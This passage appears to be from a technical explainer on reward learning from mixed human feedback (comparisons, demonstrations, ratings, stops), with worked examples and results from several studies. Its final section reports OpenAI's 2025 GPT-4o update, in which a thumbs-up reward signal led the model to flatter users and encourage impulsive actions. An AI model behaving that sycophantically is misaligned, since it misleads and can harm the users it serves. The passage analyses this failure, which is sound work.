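λ measures how unforgiving she is, and ρ sets how much earlier mistakes still count. Statisticians call h a *hazard*. Suppose λ is 1, ρ is 0.5, and the robot takes three steps along route A. If the rug matters to the owner (hypothesis 1), the second step, onto the rug, loses 1 unit and the other steps lose nothing. The hazards for the three steps are 0, 0.63 and 0.39. She stops the robot at the second step with probability 0.63 and at the third with probability 0.14, and lets it finish with probability 0.22.

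If only speed matters (hypothesis 2), every step along route A is optimal, so the hazard is always 0. Letting the robot finish therefore favours hypothesis 2 by about 4.5 to 1. Any stop, even an accidental press of the button, rules hypothesis 2 out permanently, because the exact model does not allow for mistaken stops.

All four likelihoods use the same *reward encoder*, a neural network that takes in a state and an action and outputs a mean and a variance for the reward. Training draws rewards from these distributions, computes the probability of the feedback given those rewards, and adjusts the network to increase it. One extra term penalises the network for moving far from a standard prior. Another keeps the rewards consistent with a second network's estimates of long-run values.

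The encoder treats uncertainty about the reward for each state-action pair as independent of the others. For example, its distribution can show that the rewards for crossing the living-room rug and the hall rug are both uncertain, but not that learning one would reveal the other.

Baur and colleagues simulated all the feedback. In the table, 0 is the score of random behaviour and 100 is the score of a nearly optimal agent trained on the true reward. A dash means they didn't report that comparison.

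| Environment | Comparisons | Demonstrations | Ratings | Stops | All types, joint | Separate models, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 59.2 | 80.4 | 41.1 | 84.1 | 100.0 | 54.9 |
| Grid with sparse rewards | 80.0 | 95.0 | 58.8 | 90.0 | 100.0 | 94.1 |
| Grid with a trap | 78.3 | 46.5 | 60.4 | 46.1 | 95.3 | 47.3 |
| Acrobot | 74.4 | 99.7 | 99.2 | 99.5 | 97.9 | – |
| CartPole | 92.2 | 97.4 | 100.0 | 96.5 | 100.0 | – |
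| LunarLander | 47.5 | 115.7 | 56.6 | 69.3 | 93.5 | 59.9 |

Joint learning outperformed averaging in every comparison the researchers made. On the grids, it also took about 5 seconds per run, while Markov chain Monte Carlo took about 155.

The advantage over single types is less clear, because the joint learner had more feedback. On each grid, it received 64 comparisons, 64 ratings, 256 stops and one demonstration, while the demonstration-only learner received only the demonstration. Baur and colleagues therefore ran another test that gave every learner the same amount of feedback, 64 pieces in total on the grids. All four types together then scored 61.9, 52.9 and 46.3 on the cliff, sparse and trap grids, while the best pair of types on each scored 99.1, 88.2 and 75.5. Comparisons alone also beat the full mixture on the sparse and trap grids. On the other three tasks, the full mixture equalled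 or came close to the best single type.

A search program chose how to divide the 64 pieces of feedback among the types. It could have nearly matched the best pair of types by giving the other two very few pieces, so the low scores partly reflect how hard it is to find a good division. The program also scored each division using the true reward, which a real designer wouldn't know.

MAVRL removes the loss weights for each feedback type, but Baur and colleagues still set the reliability (β) of comparisons and demonstrations by hand. Their claim that it removes the need to choose how much each type should weigh is therefore only partly right. On the grids, the simulated people had a β of 5 for comparisons and 10 for demonstrations, and the learner was given the same values. With a suitable prior, the framework could in principle infer β from the data instead.

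The method also weights feedback types in two less obvious ways. Demonstrations and stops depend on long-run values, so they affect the reward estimate only through the consistency term. The researchers tune the multiplier on that term, which partly controls how much those two types count. The training objective also averages the log-likelihoods within each type, whereas Bayes' rule would add them. As written, the objective gives the one demonstration on a grid the same total weight as all 256 stops. In the equal-budget test, the researchers also tuned whether to use importance weighting, which may correct this imbalance.

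The learner was also tested with wrong assumptions about how reliable the feedback was. When simulated people answered comparisons almost at random (β = 0.01) and the learner assumed a β of 5, it kept at least 90% of its score on every grid. Corrupted ratings or stops did no more damage than that. But when the learner assumed a β of 10 for one demonstration and the true value was 0.1, its score fell to 38 on the cliff grid, 50 on the sparse grid and 73 on the trap grid, despite the other 384 pieces of feedback.

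### Which kind to ask for

A robot that can request feedback also has to choose which kind to request. Jeon and colleagues propose asking for the type with the highest *expected information gain*:

information gain = average of log(P(c | r) ÷ P(c))

P(c | r) is the likelihood of the answer c given the reward function r, and P(c) is the probability the robot assigns to that answer before asking. The average runs over the reward functions the robot considers possible and the answers each would produce. With base-2 logarithms, the gain is in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

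Suppose the robot is in a larger room and has four equally likely hypotheses about the reward. Under each hypothesis, a different route is worth 1 and every other route is worth 0. Another 16 clumsy routes are worth 0 under all four. The robot can ask for a demonstration, which could be any of the 20 routes, or for a comparison between two of the four routes that might be worth 1.

| β, the same for both types | Gain from a demonstration | Gain from a comparison |
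|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 bits | 0.08 bits |
| 3 | 0.73 bits | 0.36 bits |
| 5 | 1.65 bits | 0.47 bits |

A careful owner's demonstration gives nearly the 2 bits needed to identify the right hypothesis among the four. A careless owner usually demonstrates one of the clumsy routes, which gives no information about the hypotheses. The comparison prevents this by leaving those routes out. The designer can also account for the owner's time. At β = 3, a 5-second comparison gives about three times as much information per second as a 30-second demonstration.

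Jeon and colleagues tested the order in which to request different kinds of feedback, using four simulated grids to teach the reward and four to test it. Demonstrations were the best choice early on, and comparisons became better later for fine-tuning. Once all the remaining reward functions agree on the best route, another demonstration of it adds nothing, but a comparison between two worse routes can still separate them. The simulated people never made mistakes, so each answer ruled out every reward function inconsistent with it. The selection rule also judged demonstrations by the expected number of reward functions left and comparisons by the worst case, which made comparisons look less useful.

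Ghosal and colleagues found that whether demonstrations or comparisons are more informative depends on β. When simulated people chose very badly, comparisons were more informative, even with the same β for both. A robot that always starts with demonstrations therefore needs some evidence that its owner can demonstrate the task reasonably well.

The setting can matter as much as the type of feedback. In the living room, route A crosses 3 metres of rug and saves 6 seconds compared with route B, which avoids the rug. One owner loses 4 units of reward per metre of rug and 1 per second, and another loses 2 per metre and doesn't care about time. Both prefer route B by 6 units, so their choices between these routes can't distinguish the two owners, however many they make. In a hall where avoiding 1 metre of rug takes an extra 16 seconds, the first owner would choose to cross it and the second would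 choose to go round.

In July 2026, Larian and colleagues proved a general version of this result and used it to design a teaching method called HSCOT. It repeatedly picks the environment that adds the most new constraints on the reward, then picks feedback within the chosen environments in the same way. They tested HSCOT on two sets of 50 simulated grids, holding back ten in each set for testing. In one set, HSCOT led to zero regret on the unseen grids with every type of feedback. In the other, which contained lava, regret was close to zero. Picking the same amount of feedback at random led to higher regret.

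HSCOT also used fewer environments than random teaching. With demonstrations, it needed an average of 4.3 ordinary grids and 5.5 lava grids, compared with 5.2 and 7.1 for random teaching. With emergency stops, which constrain the reward least, it needed 5.8 and 12.0, compared with 6.9 and 15.0. On the lava grids, randomly selected stops were more informative than randomly selected comparisons, because stops tended to occur just before the robot entered the lava, while two random paths rarely differed in whether they touched it. A type of feedback may therefore look uninformative only because the questions were badly chosen.

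These results show what an ideal teacher could achieve. HSCOT's teacher knows the true reward function and never makes a mistake, so a robot can't use the method to plan its own questions.

### Signals with a common cause

Joint inference usually assumes that signals of different types are conditionally independent. This assumption can seem safer than it is when the feedback looks varied. Suppose the owner demonstrates route B (β = 3), chooses it over route A in the app (β = 3), and later pushes the robot from A to B (β = 1). If the signals are independent, the odds that the rug matters to her rise to exp(7), or about 1,100 to 1.

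But on one evening in ten, she keeps the robot off the rug, whatever she thinks of the rug, because a cat is asleep on it. If all three signals came from the same evening, the cat could explain them all. With that possibility included, the demonstration alone gives odds of 6.7 to 1, and all three signals together give only 6.9 to 1, because the second and third signals do little to rule out the cat. A comparison made the following week would add much more.

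The simulations can't show how much damage this does. Baur and colleagues generate each simulated answer independently given the reward, so the answers have no shared source of error. Metz and colleagues use the same expert behaviour as both demonstrations and corrections. Because they average separate models, that behaviour enters the average twice. A joint model that multiplied the likelihoods could count the same evidence twice.

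A designer can model the shared cause as a context variable, collect feedback on different days and in different rooms, or limit the total weight of signals that arrive together. Mixing feedback types doesn't solve the problem by itself.

### The choice of feedback type

If the owner can choose how to respond, her choice of feedback type is also evidence. Jeon and colleagues give this meta-choice its own likelihood:

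P(type i | r) = exp(β₀ · average r under type i) ÷ Σ exp(β₀ · average r under type j)

The averages are over the robot behaviour the person expects each type of feedback to produce, and β₀ measures how reliably she picks the most suitable type.

Suppose the owner switches the robot off as it sets out on route A. Besides the two usual hypotheses, the robot considers a third, that she wants it to stay where it is. Each hypothesis starts with a probability of one third. Halting is worth 0.5 under the first two hypotheses. Under the third, halting is worth 1 and both routes are worth 0.

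| | If she could only stop the robot or let it continue | If she could also have pushed it onto route B |
|---|---|---|
| The rug matters | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| Only speed matters | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| She wants it to stay put | 0.49 | 0.72 |

The calculation uses β = 3 and, for simplicity, puts all her options in a single choice set. If she cared only about the rug, pushing the robot onto route B would have given her a better result than halting it. She didn't push it, which is evidence against that hypothesis.

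A robot that wrongly assumes its owner could have pushed it will dismiss her real concern about the rug. This problem doesn't arise when the robot asks for a particular type of feedback, because the owner didn't choose the type. A system that collects both requested and volunteered feedback should record which is which.

### An added reward signal in ChatGPT

OpenAI added a new kind of feedback when training an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT (OpenAI, 2025, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*). The updated model, released on 25 April 2025, flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

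The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened the influence of the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers.

This can happen without any change to the main reward. Suppose the main reward is 1 unit higher for a frank answer than for a flattering one, while the thumbs reward is 2 units higher for the flattering answer. If the total is the main reward plus w times the thumbs reward, the frank answer leads by 1 − 2w, so the flattering answer wins when w exceeds 0.5. The influence of one signal therefore depends on the size and weight of all the others, and a designer who adds a signal has to check the balance again.

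We can't tell from this case what the right weight would have been, or whether the thumbs signal alone would have caused the problem. The account gives no weights and no results from training the same model without the thumbs signal. OpenAI also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and it suggests that changes that each looked beneficial alone may have caused the problem together.

The case also does not show that joint inference would have prevented the failure. A joint model with too high a β for thumbs-up clicks could make the same mistake. The clicks may also have accurately recorded what users liked at that moment, in which case the error was treating them as evidence of what users wanted overall. OpenAI's small-scale user tests before the launch had looked positive, but those users were probably reacting to the same agreeable tone that led others to click thumbs-up.
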